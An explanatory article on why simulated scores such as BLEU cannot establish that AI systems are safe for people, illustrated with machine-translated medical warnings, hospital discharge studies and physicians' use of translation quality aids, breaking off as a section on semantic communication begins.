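# Socio-technical evaluation of AI systems in deployment: why simulated scores such as BLEU do not establish safety for people

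## How BLEU works and what a claim of safety requires

Socio-technical evaluation assesses a technical system together with the people who use it, the organisation that runs it and the people affected by its errors. The older and far more common practice in artificial intelligence is for engineers to run a system on stored test data and compute a score, without involving users or others affected. These scores are easy to produce and repeat, and developers and buyers often rely on them when deciding whether a system is ready for use.

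BLEU, short for Bilingual Evaluation Understudy, is one of the best-known simulated scores. Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM introduced it in 2002 as a stand-in for human judges of machine translation, who were slow and expensive. It scores a machine's translation from 0 to 1, often multiplied by 100, based on how many short word sequences the translation shares with a human translation of the same passage.

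BLEU is a metric, a rule that turns a system's outputs into a number. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a metric, which developers use to compare systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, into three parts: the phenomenon of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the stored answer. A simulation replaces some part of the real setting with a model of it, such as an artificial radio channel or a language model that plays a patient. Deployment is use by real people for real purposes.

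BLEU compares texts, so on these definitions it is not a simulation. A BLEU score becomes simulation-only evidence when it is the only evidence for a claim about real use, because no user has read the translations and nobody has looked at what happened afterwards.

### Computing the score

The idea behind BLEU, as Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, puts it, is that a machine translation is better the closer it comes to professional human ones. To measure closeness, a program takes every run of one, two, three and four consecutive words in the output and works out what share of them also occurs in the human reference. Each run earns credit only as often as it appears in the reference, so a system gains nothing by repeating common words. Papineni takes single-word matches as a sign that the content has come across and longer matches as a sign of fluency. The formula is

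$$\text{BLEU} = BP \times \exp\left(\sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \log p_n\right)$$

Here p_n, called a precision, is the share of the output's runs of n words that match the reference, and each weight w_n is 1/4. The exponential part is the geometric mean of the four precisions, or the fourth root of their product. BP is the brevity penalty, without which a short fragment of matching words could score perfectly. It equals 1 if the output is longer than the reference, and otherwise exp(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the reference in words and c is the length of the output.

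In this example, the reference is the ten-word warning "do not take this medicine with alcohol or other sedatives", and two systems each produce a nine-word output.

| Output | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "do take this medicine with alcohol or other sedatives" | 9/9 | 7/8 | 6/7 | 5/6 | 0.895 | 0.80 |
| B: "never take this drug with alcohol or other sedatives" | 7/9 | 5/8 | 3/7 | 2/6 | 0.895 | 0.46 |

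Output A omits the word "not". Its nine words all occur in the reference, and among its two-, three- and four-word runs, only the one at each length that begins "do take" fails to match. The product of its precisions is 0.625, the fourth root of that is 0.889, and the brevity penalty lowers the score to about 0.80. Output B means the same as the reference, but "never" and "drug" don't appear in the reference, so no run containing either word matches. The product falls to 0.069 and the score to about 0.46. The translation that tells a patient to mix a medicine with alcohol therefore scores far above the one that forbids it. Rico Sennrich, a machine translation researcher then at the University of Edinburgh, told the trade publication Slator that BLEU may deduct very little for a small change that completely alters the meaning.

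BLEU allows several references, so an obvious fix is to add output B's wording as a second one. B then scores 1, but A's score also rises, to 0.89. The usual convention compares an output's length with the reference closest in length, which now has nine words, so A no longer receives a brevity penalty. Adding references fixes the unfair scoring of good paraphrases, but the missing "not" still lowers the score about as little as before.

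BLEU was designed to score whole test sets. An evaluator pools the counts over all the sentences before computing the precisions, so a translator's odd choice of synonym in one place tends to have little effect. At that scale Papineni reported a correlation of 0.99 with human judgments for Chinese into English, though later studies of BLEU's validity give a more mixed picture. Pooling also hides rare errors. If a system reproduced 1,000 ten-word warnings like the one above exactly, except for one dropped "not", it would score about 0.9998. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) found differences as large as 1.8 points on the 100-point scale between common ways of configuring BLEU, mostly from different rules for splitting the reference text into words. For the system's score to fall by that much, roughly ninety of the thousand warnings would have to lose their "not". Real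 systems score far below 100, so the comparison is only an illustration, but it gives a sense of how many reversed meanings could be hidden in a difference that researchers would attribute to configuration.

BLEU is still used despite its age. *TensorBLEU* (2025) describes a fast version for scoring individual sentences during model training, whereas BLEU's inventors intended it for comparisons over a whole test set.

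### From a score to a claim of safety

Translation quality is what social scientists call a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) defines as a theoretical quantity that nobody can measure directly, the way they can measure height. Researchers therefore measure a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the construct and is easier to measure. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. Safety is also a construct. *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the absence or successful mitigation of danger or harm. The shared word sequences that BLEU counts are at best a proxy for good translation, which is itself only a proxy for people not being harmed.

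That alone does not make the inference illegitimate. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, borrow from educational testing the view that validity belongs to a particular conclusion someone draws from a score, and that the conclusion follows from the score together with a set of assumptions. The work lies in writing the assumptions down and finding evidence for each. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to print machine-translated warnings on its labels, and the vendor reports a BLEU score of 45 out of 100. For that number to support the claim that the labels are safe, four things have to hold:

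1. The score reflects the quality of the output.
2. The test resembles the use.
3. People act on the output as the evaluators assumed.
4. The errors that remain do tolerable harm to everyone they reach.

The missing "not" is enough to make the score an unreliable measure of quality, as is a faulty reference or a change in the rules for splitting words. A vendor could partly fix this by having bilingual readers grade a sample of the output for reversed or missing meaning, which would cost little compared with supporting the later assumptions.

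It is easy to misjudge whether the test resembles the use, because both are called "translation". Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, proposes comparing five things on each side: the object under test, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome recorded and the period. The pharmacy could differ from the vendor on all five. The vendor may have scored a bare model on complete sentences from last year's news. The pharmacy would be printing the output of a later product, with an added drug glossary, from clipped phrases like "1 tab at night", and it cares about dosing mistakes, which BLEU does not count. Reynolds gives a real example of how a change of object can lead to a false claim. Sellers of legal research software advertised their tools as free of hallucinations because the tools drew on authoritative databases, treating a property of one component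 as evidence about the whole product. When Magesh and colleagues tested two of the products, they found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

Test cases can also differ from real ones in less obvious ways. Bean and colleagues point to benchmarks that reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics competition that bans calculators. The question writers choose numbers that are easy to work with on paper, so success on these questions would not predict success with large and awkward numbers, and drug labels contain many awkward ones.

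Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a benchmark for image classification, by following the original collection method. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new images but kept their order. From this and similar results, Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet supports rankings of models much better than absolute levels of performance. Practitioners treat BLEU in much the same way. John Tinsley, who ran the translation company Iconic, told Slator that a score of 35 "seems okay" but has no meaningful relation to the quality of the output, and that his firm used BLEU to compare versions of a system during development. Papineni meant BLEU for this purpose, to let developers weed out bad ideas quickly, and the pharmacy's predicament doesn't count against that use. But a ranking can't establish that a system is safe enough for the pharmacy, because even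 the best of five systems may be too dangerous to print from.

A safety claim also makes assumptions about what people do, including the person who reads the label and perhaps a pharmacist who checks it first. Researchers can study human review separately, for example by measuring how often reviewers catch mistakes, but multiplying the results of separate studies together can give the wrong answer. Reynolds shows why with a hypothetical from law. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly when the questioner supplies the relevant texts, and lawyers reviewing drafts from a research tool catch 99% of invented citations. Both findings can be true while a fifth of the finished memos are defective, if the tool's search misses a controlling case on 20% of requests and neither study counted missing cases.

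A subtler failure remains when the two studies do count the same thing on the same cases. Write B for a system's benchmark score, D for the state of the draft and Z for the outcome after review. The chance of a given outcome at a given score is

$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_{d} P(Z \mid D = d, B)\, P(D = d \mid B)$$

The formula multiplies the probability of each possible state of the draft at this score by the probability of the outcome after such a draft from such a system is reviewed, then adds the results. A benchmark study can supply the probability of a defective draft at each score. The formula also needs reviewers' success rate on drafts from systems with this score, but a study of reviewers usually supplies only their average success across all systems, P(Z | D). That average can be used instead if the score gives no further information about the outcome of review once the state of the draft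 is known.

Reynolds suggests how that condition might fail: lawyers reviewing drafts spot the citations that weak systems invent but miss the authorities that strong systems leave out. In an invented example, a low-scoring system produces 90 defective drafts, of which reviewers catch 88, and a high-scoring system given the same requests produces 10, of which they catch 2. The overall catch rate is 90%, so an evaluator who applied it to the high-scoring system would expect one defect to slip through. Eight do, compared with two from the low-scoring system. A pharmacist checking fluent labels that occasionally omit a "not" could miss errors in the same way, although only a study of pharmacists would settle that.

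The errors that remain after review must still be tolerable, and that depends less on their frequency than on their severity, meaning how much harm an error does if it takes effect. A clumsy phrase and a tenfold overdose each count as one error. Averages also don't show who bears the risk. If 95% of the labels are in Spanish with an error rate of 1%, and 5% are in Somali with an error rate of 21%, the chain can truthfully report an overall rate of 2%. A Somali-speaking customer may never learn that a machine wrote her label, but she is a stakeholder in the system, a term that covers anyone who uses it, runs it or bears the consequences of its errors.

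Freiesleben and Zezulka, following the measurement theorist Michael Kane, set three conditions on any rule that turns a score into a decision. The rule should reflect the real benefits and drawbacks of acting, be fair across the relevant groups, and have no bad effects on the wider system compared with the alternatives. More test data would not fully settle whether a rule meets these conditions. How much risk is acceptable, and compared with what (no translated label, or a human translator available only on Thursdays), is partly a question of values, and the people at risk have a fair claim to a say in it.

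The pharmacy could instead take a sample of its own labels, pay bilingual pharmacists to check them, and ask customers in each language to show what they would do after reading them. Reynolds calls this "replacement", meaning that direct evidence from the place of use replaces the long inference from the benchmark. This evidence can support the local decision even if the benchmark was a poor guide, but it is slower and more expensive to gather. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US standards institute, says that automated benchmarks cannot meet every objective of evaluation but recommends them where time, expertise or money is short. That is reasonable advice for a first screening, but it is harder to accept as a reason to stop there when a mistake could put someone in hospital.

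### Three layers of evaluation

*Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh et al., 2023), from Google DeepMind, presents the best-known framework for evaluating what scores leave out. It starts from the observation that AI systems need both people and machines to work as intended. It draws on safety engineering, where an older approach examined each component for possible failures and treated the combined results as an assessment of the whole system. That approach suited hazardous materials in closed processes, but it suits software much less well because people interact with software in ways its makers did not plan. The framework has three layers, each adding more of the context.

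At the innermost layer, capability, evaluators test the system and its technical parts, including its training data and outputs. BLEU belongs to this layer. The next layer, human interaction, covers what happens to people who use the system or meet its outputs: whether it does its job at the point of use, for whom it works well, and whether they come to rely on it too much. The outermost layer, systemic impact, covers effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment, some of which appear only once very many people use a system.

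Misinformation is the paper's running example. A capability test can measure how often a model produces false statements, but finding out whether people believe them takes a study with readers, because belief depends on who is reading, in what setting, and whether the product marks its content as synthetic. A model that produces fewer false statements than another might still mislead more people. Damage to public trust also depends on conditions outside the product, such as whether a country has working fact-checkers.

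The three layers correspond only loosely to the pharmacy's four assumptions. Capability tests provide evidence about output quality and, if the test items are well chosen, about whether the test resembles actual use. Studies of human interaction provide evidence about how people act. Deciding whether the harm is tolerable depends on evidence from the outer two layers and also on a judgment that no measurement can supply. Evaluators can work on all three layers at once, so a system does not have to pass one layer before they study it at the next.

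Weidinger and colleagues include forecasts and simulations among the methods for evaluating systemic impact, because some effects of a system cannot be known before its release and a model of them is better than nothing. But they hold that evaluating human interaction always requires human participants. In 2023 they judged the use of simulated people in social science to be in its infancy and too unreliable to support responsible decisions about AI development. The technique has advanced a good deal since then, and whether simulated users can now replace real ones in these evaluations is an empirical question.

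Along with the framework, the researchers published a survey of every safety evaluation that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023 and that had been applied to a generative AI system. They sorted the evaluations by layer. Weidinger and Isaac (2023) report in *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* that 85.6% addressed capability, 9.1% human interaction and 5.3% systemic impact.

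These figures cover only the evaluations that one group knew of in 2023. They also count a year-long study in a clinic and a small set of test questions equally, so the imbalance in effort may have been less extreme than the imbalance in number. The direction of the imbalance is hard to doubt, though, because Rauh and colleagues systematically searched the literature up to December 2023 and again found that few evaluations examined a model's context as well as the model itself. The gap remained in March 2026, at least for systems already in use. In a NIST report on monitoring AI after deployment, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) found that demand was growing but validated methods, and even a common vocabulary, were still at an early stage.

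A division of labour may be part of the explanation. Weidinger and Isaac assign capability tests mainly to model developers, human interaction to the firms that build applications on the models and to designated public authorities, and systemic impact to wider public bodies. Each group is well placed to do its own share. But the developer can compute a score in an afternoon without seeing how the system is used at the pharmacy counter, and probably isn't known to the customer who took the wrong dose.

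## Machine translation in hospitals

The pharmacy's safety claim depended first on the assumption that BLEU scores reflect translation quality. Machine translation researchers have tested that assumption for two decades, mostly by checking whether BLEU ranks translations in the same order as human raters do. In medical studies, clinicians can also judge how a mistranslated sentence might affect a patient who follows it.

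### BLEU's record in its own field

By the mid-2000s, conference papers on machine translation routinely offered a higher BLEU score as proof of a better system, without showing any translations. Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, argued that a higher score is neither sufficient nor necessary for a better translation. It isn't sufficient because BLEU checks word order only within short runs. Someone could cut the output between any two neighbouring words that don't appear side by side in a reference translation, then shuffle the pieces without losing a match. An output of k words with b matching pairs splits into k − b pieces, so at least (k − b)! arrangements score as well as the original. One output from a 2005 evaluation had 18 words, counting punctuation marks, and ten matching pairs, which gives 8!, or 40,320,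 arrangements, including one that begins "which will he was, when taken appeared calm to the American plane".

No real system shuffles its sentences like this, and the number of arrangements shrinks as translations improve. Stronger evidence comes from two cases in which BLEU scores were misleading about real systems.

In the 2005 round of an annual evaluation by NIST, two judges scored each sentence from 1 to 5 for fluency and for adequacy, which is how much of the reference translation's meaning it conveyed. The judges ranked one Arabic-to-English entry first, but it came sixth on BLEU. The entry was unusual because English speakers working without the Arabic had chosen among machine-made alternatives for each phrase and then edited the result. For instance, they wrote that an Iranian official "will not attend" a conference where the reference had "would boycott", which is good English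 but matches few of the reference's words. Across the seven entries, BLEU accounted for only 14% of the variation in adequacy scores. When Callison-Burch and colleagues removed the edited entry, the figure rose to 87%.

For the other case, they ran their own comparison of French-to-English translation by Systran, a commercial system built on hand-written rules, and two statistical systems, which learn from large collections of translated text. They trained one of the statistical systems on only a sixty-fourth of the data to bring its BLEU score down to just above Systran's. Three judges then rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that BLEU had vastly underestimated the quality of Systran's translations.

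Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU is suitable for comparing systems built in similar ways and for tracking broad changes to a single system. They advised against using it to compare very different systems or to monitor improvements that occur infrequently in a test set. Both warnings apply to hospitals. A hospital today may well be choosing between a conventional translation tool and a general-purpose language model, and mistranslated doses are rare in almost any test set.

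Two counterexamples can't show how often BLEU fails. Reiter (2018) studied this in *A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU*, using a method from clinical medicine in which the search terms and inclusion criteria are fixed in advance and every qualifying result is then extracted. The review covers 284 correlations between BLEU and human evaluations, reported in 34 papers. Reiter compares BLEU to the proxies that medical researchers use, such as the level of virus in an AIDS patient's blood. Reiter also takes the thresholds from medicine, counting a correlation of 0.85 or more as high, 0.70 to 0.85 as medium and anything lower as low.

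Most of the correlations were medium or high for comparisons between whole translation systems, but they were poor for individual texts and for systems that generate language without translating it. Reiter therefore endorses BLEU for diagnosing translation systems during development, but not for use outside translation, as the main evidence in a scientific paper, or for judging single texts. The last of these limits applies to discharge sheets, the instructions that patients take home from hospital.

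High correlations between BLEU and human judgement have not held consistently, even on nearly the same task. In ten successive rounds of an annual competition, BLEU was compared with human rankings of systems that translated news between German and English. For translation into English, the correlation was 0.12 in 2008 and 0.90 in 2013. For translation into German, it ranged from −0.43 to 0.83. A good correlation on news therefore gives little assurance that BLEU will match human judgement of translated discharge sheets.

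Only one of the 34 papers Reiter reviewed compared the BLEU scores of systems with how well people performed a task using the output, and every correlation it reported was low or negative. None of the papers measured effects on real users. Reiter suspects that medical researchers would not accept such validation studies. He suggests that companies that test new versions on live customers could publish how the results compare with BLEU.

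### Learned metrics and the raters they imitate

Many researchers have since turned to metrics trained on human ratings. The organisers of a 2022 competition for translation metrics put the advice "Stop using BLEU" in the title of their results. The best-known family of learned metrics is COMET. Its 2022 version uses a neural network already trained on text in many languages to turn the source sentence, the machine's translation and a human reference into lists of numbers called embeddings. Sentences with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings, so writing "drug" for "medicine" need not lower the score much. The network then computes a score from the three embeddings. COMET's developers adjusted the network until its scores came close to the ratings people had given to earlier machine translations.

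A related metric, COMETKiwi, scores translations without a reference, which is called quality estimation. This matters in hospitals because no reference translation exists for instructions a doctor has just written.

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) tests such metrics each year by comparing their scores with new human ratings. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports tests on 16 language pairs, with output from around 20 translation systems in each. Large language models prompted or trained to act as judges were best at ranking whole systems. On individual passages, the top three were older reference-based metrics that had not been trained on human ratings. One of them, chrF, counts shared runs of characters. Lavie and colleagues call this result surprising and ask for further analysis. Test sets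 designed to expose weaknesses also showed that current metrics can give high scores to fluent text unrelated to the source, and that their scores match human ratings poorly for languages with little training data.

In 2026 the language models did well on individual passages too. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) reproduces results from that year's competition, some of which appear below. A value of 1 would mean perfect agreement with the human raters.

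| Evaluator | How it works | Agreement on single passages | Agreement on whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | language model as judge | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | language model as judge | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | learned from ratings | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | shared runs of characters | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| spBLEU | BLEU computed on pieces of words | 0.566 | 0.885 |
| gemba-poly | language model as judge (Llama 3.3 70B) | 0.510 | 0.884 |

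The best evaluators based on language models clearly beat the conventional metrics. The Hunyuan team writes that all of them do, but gemba-poly scores below both chrF and spBLEU, a variant of BLEU, in every column. The BLEU variant also ranked whole systems slightly better than COMET-22 did.

All of these numbers measure agreement with raters who weren't judging harm. The raters marked the faulty parts of translated news, short stories, social media and speech, and graded each error minor or major. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) counts 561,481 marked errors in the 2026 data, 49.1% of them major, and reports that the error-type field was empty for every one. A lost negation in a safety warning and a ruined joke in a short story could each appear in the data as a major error.

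Under another rating scheme that WMT uses, a minor error generally deducts one point and a major error five. A discharge sheet would therefore lose more points for six awkward word choices than for naming one wrong medicine. A metric trained on these ratings would reproduce that ordering if it predicted them perfectly. Better agreement with the ratings is still useful because it makes the score a better proxy for translation quality as general readers see it, but someone with medical knowledge has to say which errors are dangerous.

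The human ratings are also noisy. When the Hunyuan team asked ten professional annotators to score the same 651 translations between Chinese and English from 0 to 100, the scores for each translation had an average standard deviation of about 16 points. If a hospital set a cut-off of 80, for example, its reviewers would disagree about which sheets passed.

### What clinicians find in the translations

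Clinical studies of translation often examine discharge instructions, which cover the diagnosis, the medicines and the warning signs that should bring the patient back. Patients usually read them at home, with nobody there to correct a misunderstanding. In 2019 Elaine Khoong and colleagues assessed Google Translate's Spanish and Chinese versions of emergency department instructions and found that most sentences were accurate. Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, report that 2% of the Spanish sentences and 8% of the Chinese sentences risked clinically significant harm.

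Those percentages are per sentence, but a patient receives a whole sheet. If errors occurred independently across sentences, 33% of 20-sentence sheets in Spanish and 81% in Chinese would contain at least one potentially harmful error. Real errors probably cluster in sheets full of drug names and abbreviations, which would lower both figures, but the risk to a patient is still well above the per-sentence rate.

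The tool used in the early studies has since changed, and later work also tested language models. According to a summary in Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues (2025), *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages*, Google Translate and ChatGPT performed comparably on discharge instructions in Spanish and Portuguese. Both did significantly worse on adequacy, fluency and clinical risk in languages with less training data, such as Haitian Creole.

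Nigatu and colleagues studied Amharic and Tigrinya, two languages of the Horn of Africa. They took 500 English sentences for each language, half from World Health Organization health information and half from a Boston hospital's discharge summaries, and ran them through Google Translate. Native speakers labelled each translation as adequate or inadequate and graded its clinical risk on a scale from insignificant to life-threatening. A physician who speaks both languages then checked the labels.

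Across the two languages, 46.6% of the translated discharge sentences and 38.5% of the general health sentences were inadequate. In each language, more than 17% of the mistranslated discharge sentences carried a high clinical risk. Among the inadequate Amharic translations, 7.75% of those from the discharge summaries were life-threatening, compared with a single sentence from the general health information. These rates do not represent everyday use, because the researchers wanted a wide variety of errors and deliberately included many sentences that came back garbled when Google Translate translated them back into English. They also selected for medical terms.

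The individual errors are more informative than the error rates. In Tigrinya, Google Translate consistently rendered "antibiotics" as "insecticide", so one patient's sheet would have told them to take insecticide by mouth at home. An Amharic translation dropped the word "amoxicillin" but kept the dose, telling the patient to take 500 mg twice a day without naming the drug. A patient whose instructions forbade putting weight on a limb would have read "strict weight bearing". In a warning to call the doctor after gaining 5 pounds, the translation changed the amount to 5 kilograms, more than twice as much. Mistranslated medical terms accounted for most of the high-risk and life-threatening errors. Omissions made up a larger share of the life-threatening errors than of the high-risk ones, because a missing word was sometimes a negation or the name of a drug.

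BLEU can be compared with the clinical grades for only one of these sets, the Amharic health information, because the others had no reference translations. Google Translate scored 47.82 out of 100 on that set, slightly more than the 45 that the pharmacy's imaginary vendor reported. Its published score for English to Chinese on a general test set was lower, at 38.50. Scores for different languages and test sets aren't comparable, but a buyer who saw only these two numbers could easily conclude that the Amharic translations were better than the Chinese ones.

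Nigatu and colleagues also tried two ways of improving the output without changing the translation system. They had a language model paraphrase the English in simpler words before translation, or they had Google Translate go through Arabic, which is related to Amharic and Tigrinya and which it had handled much better in a pilot. Paraphrasing cut the share of high-risk Amharic discharge sentences by 3.6 percentage points, and going through Arabic cut the Tigrinya share by 6.8 points. Paraphrasing also fixed the error with the pounds, but it introduced new mistakes, such as turning a "stump" into the remaining part of the patient's hand when the original had not named a limb. Neither method stopped "antibiotics" from becoming "insecticide". The researchers warn that a cleaner sentence can make this kind of error worse, because it has no ambiguity to make the patient suspicious.

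An Australian pilot study published in April 2026 shows how little researchers can learn about safety when nobody with clinical knowledge reads the translations. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Large Language Models and Traditional Machine Translation Tools*, tested three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2) and three conventional tools (Google Translate, Bing Translator and DeepL). A palliative care specialist wrote two fictional consultation summaries, a simple one for a patient with dementia and a complex one for clinicians treating a patient with leukaemia. The tools translated both into Arabic, simplified Chinese and Vietnamese, except DeepL, which did not support Vietnamese. The researchers gave the language models one plain prompt, to imitate what a patient or relative would type. They compared the 34 translations with professional ones, using BLEU and two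 similar metrics.

In Vietnamese, Google Translate scored 0.77 on the simple summary and 0.73 on the complex one. In Chinese, Gemma's score fell from 0.52 on the simple summary to 0.25 on the complex one, where no tool scored above 0.27. The low Chinese scores could reflect wrong drug names, or just different but equally correct ways of expanding a doctor's abbreviations. The high-scoring Vietnamese translations could still contain a reversed instruction.

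The Arabic scores have another weakness. The translation agency drafted the Arabic reference with AI tools before a human translator reviewed it, so a machine translation may match it partly because another machine wrote the first version. This problem may become common for all metrics that rely on references, since professional translators now often start from a machine draft.

BLEU treats all unmatched words alike, so a high score in health care doesn't mean the translation has captured the medical terms accurately. Li and colleagues write at one point that it does, but they conclude more carefully that the scores don't indicate clinical safety, and they list the absence of expert review among the study's limitations.

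The models in the pilot date from 2024, and translation systems have improved since. The Hunyuan team found omissions or additions in 21.2% of its previous model's translations of 5,000 real-world samples. Its November 2026 model reduced that share by 74%, to about 5.5%. When translating between Chinese and 64 languages with little training data, the new model scored an average of 92 out of 100, up from 64. These large gains probably make many patients' translations safer. But the samples covered ten domains, and the team used language models to find the errors, so the results don't measure how many of the remaining omissions would matter to a patient.

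### Physicians deciding what to hand over

A translation can harm a patient only if someone passes it on, and in a hospital that person is often a physician who can't read it. Mehandru and colleagues ran an experiment on how physicians decide whether to pass a translation on, using 65 physicians who didn't know Chinese. About three in ten said they used Google Translate for discharge instructions at least once a month.

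The study used 28 sentences from six real discharge instructions, which Google Translate had translated into Chinese. Three bilingual physicians had already agreed on the adequacy and clinical risk of each translation. Fifteen were adequate, and nine carried a moderate to life-threatening risk. The participants read each sentence with its translation, decided whether to give the translation to a patient who reads only Chinese, and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They were told to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, and to ignore lawsuits and regulations.

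The physicians first did this without help. The researchers then randomly assigned them one of two aids. Thirty saw a quality estimate from a metric related to COMET, simplified to one of three labels: the translation's meaning was consistent with the source, it retained most of the meaning, or it preserved only some of it. The other 35 saw a back-translation, for which Google Translate had translated its own Chinese output back into English. Translation researchers have long distrusted back-translation because the second translation can add new errors or accidentally correct those in the Chinese.

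To measure overall performance, the researchers awarded points for each correct decision in proportion to the physician's confidence, and subtracted points for each wrong one in the same way:

$$\text{CWA} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \text{sign}(s)\,\frac{c_s}{5}$$

CWA is confidence-weighted accuracy, S is the number of sentences, and c_s is the physician's confidence about sentence s. The sign is +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one. Quality estimates significantly raised the average CWA, in the statistical sense, from 11.2 to 19.6. Back-translation raised it only from 7.9 to 8.6. A hospital that relied only on this measure would choose the quality estimates.

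The results for the riskier sentences favour the other aid. The table shows how often physicians made the right decision about six of them.

| Subject of the sentence | Clinical risk | With back-translation | With quality estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy diagnosis and medicines | life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | high | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons drained the patient's knee | high | 91% | 37% |
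| Drinking enough fluids | moderate | 89% | 40% |
| Cause of a fainting episode | moderate | 80% | 23% |
| No alcohol or driving with a painkiller | moderate | 71% | 43% |

The quality estimates explain much of the gap. Of the nine translations with moderate or greater risk, the estimator rated two as consistent with the source and five others as retaining most of the meaning. Those five included both high-risk sentences, on the antibiotics and the knee. The life-threatening sentence about epilepsy received the lowest rating, and most physicians in that group withheld the translation. They seem to have followed the labels, which works well only when the labels are right. Physicians with a back-translation could compare two English sentences and use their medical knowledge to spot a wrong drug or a missing instruction. The estimator lacked that knowledge because it was trained to assess general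 translation quality.

Quality estimates made physicians better at releasing adequate translations, and back-translation made them better at stopping inadequate ones. Part of the second effect may be general wariness, since a clumsy back-translation could make physicians distrust good translations as well as bad ones. That would lower their overall score but might still be better for the patient, depending on what happens when a doctor withholds a sheet. Confidence-weighted accuracy can't show whether it is better, because it gives the same weight to withholding a harmless sentence and handing over a dangerous one.

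Afterwards the physicians rated their confidence in using each aid at work. Their ratings averaged 2.6 out of 5 for quality estimates and 1.6 for back-translation, so they were less confident in the aid that caught more of the dangerous errors. A hospital that relied on a user satisfaction survey would have chosen the aid that caught fewer of these errors, as would one that relied on the overall score. When asked what they would like instead, the physicians most wanted a plain verdict on whether the translation was correct, an explanation of where the errors were, and categories of error that matter in medicine.

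The experiment was small, and its physicians were volunteers recruited for convenience. They judged translations for one language pair, with error-prone sentences over-represented, and no real patient received a translation. The researchers describe the patient's side as equally important but leave it to later work. The study still comes closer to real use than any grading of translations, because it measured what physicians would do with the machine's output before it reached a patient.

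### The American rule on human review

In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that requires a qualified human translator to review machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or meaningful access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. A discharge sheet can easily meet all three conditions. The rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, which forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money, including most American hospitals. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but left the translation requirement in place.

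The duty depends on what the text is for. The rule sets no threshold for BLEU or any other metric, so a vendor can't satisfy it with a high score. The back-translation check in Mehandru's experiment wouldn't be enough either, because a physician who knows no Chinese isn't a qualified translator. The rule therefore covers the errors that physicians missed with either aid, if a translator is available and has time to read the sheet before the patient goes home.

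### When the alternative is no translation

Hospitals often have no translator available. Nigatu and colleagues note that patients who speak languages with few digital resources frequently can't get an interpreter, and these are also the languages that machines translate worst. A strict requirement for human review may leave a Tigrinya speaker with instructions in English. Patients who misunderstand their discharge instructions are less likely to follow them, so instructions in a language the patient can't read are also dangerous, though nobody counts the harm as a translation error.

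This is the strongest argument for imperfect translation, and the figures for Spanish support it. If 98% of sentences carry no significant risk, a patient who would otherwise have nothing to read probably benefits from having the sheet. A patient who has had an interpreter can also benefit, because people forget much of what they are told as they leave an emergency department and can check a written version later.

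The argument is weaker for Amharic and Tigrinya. A patient who can't read an English sheet knows it, and may ask a relative or call the hospital. A patient who reads in fluent Tigrinya that the hospital has prescribed insecticide might also ask, because the mistake is absurd. But errors such as "5 kilograms" and "strict weight bearing" look like ordinary instructions, so the patient has no reason to ask. Instead of choosing between raw machine translation and no translation, a hospital could have translators prepare its most common instructions in advance, use machine translation for the rest, and print the English alongside so that a pharmacist or a bilingual relative can check a dose.

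Whether an unreviewed sheet does more good than harm in a particular language depends on what patients do with it at home. To find out, researchers would have to compare patients who receive machine-translated instructions with similar patients who receive only usual care, and check which medicines they took and who came back to hospital. Khoong, Nigatu, Li and Mehandru did not make this comparison, and none of them asked patients which risk they would rather take.

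## AI-compressed messages over simulated radio links

In the hospital studies, the errors arose before anyone sent the text. In semantic communication, a design that researchers propose for future mobile networks, the text can change in transit. Today's networks turn a message into bits and try to deliver those bits exactly. In a semantic system, a neural network in the sender's device transmits a compact version of the message's meaning, and another in the receiver's device composes a sentence from whatever arrives, which may be worded differently from the original. Such a system can use less bandwidth and keep working when the signal is too weak for conventional methods. Researchers who design these systems for text adopted BLEU from machine translation, and they mostly compute it on simulated radio links.

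*Deep Learning Enabled Semantic Communication Systems* (Xie, Qin and colleagues, 2020) introduced DeepSC, the founding example for text and a common baseline in later papers. The paper builds on three levels of communication that Claude Shannon and Warren Weaver described in 1949: transmitting the symbols, conveying their meaning, and having the intended effect on what the receiver does. DeepSC works at the level of meaning, but whether a message keeps anyone safe depends on its effect.

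### From sentence to signal and back

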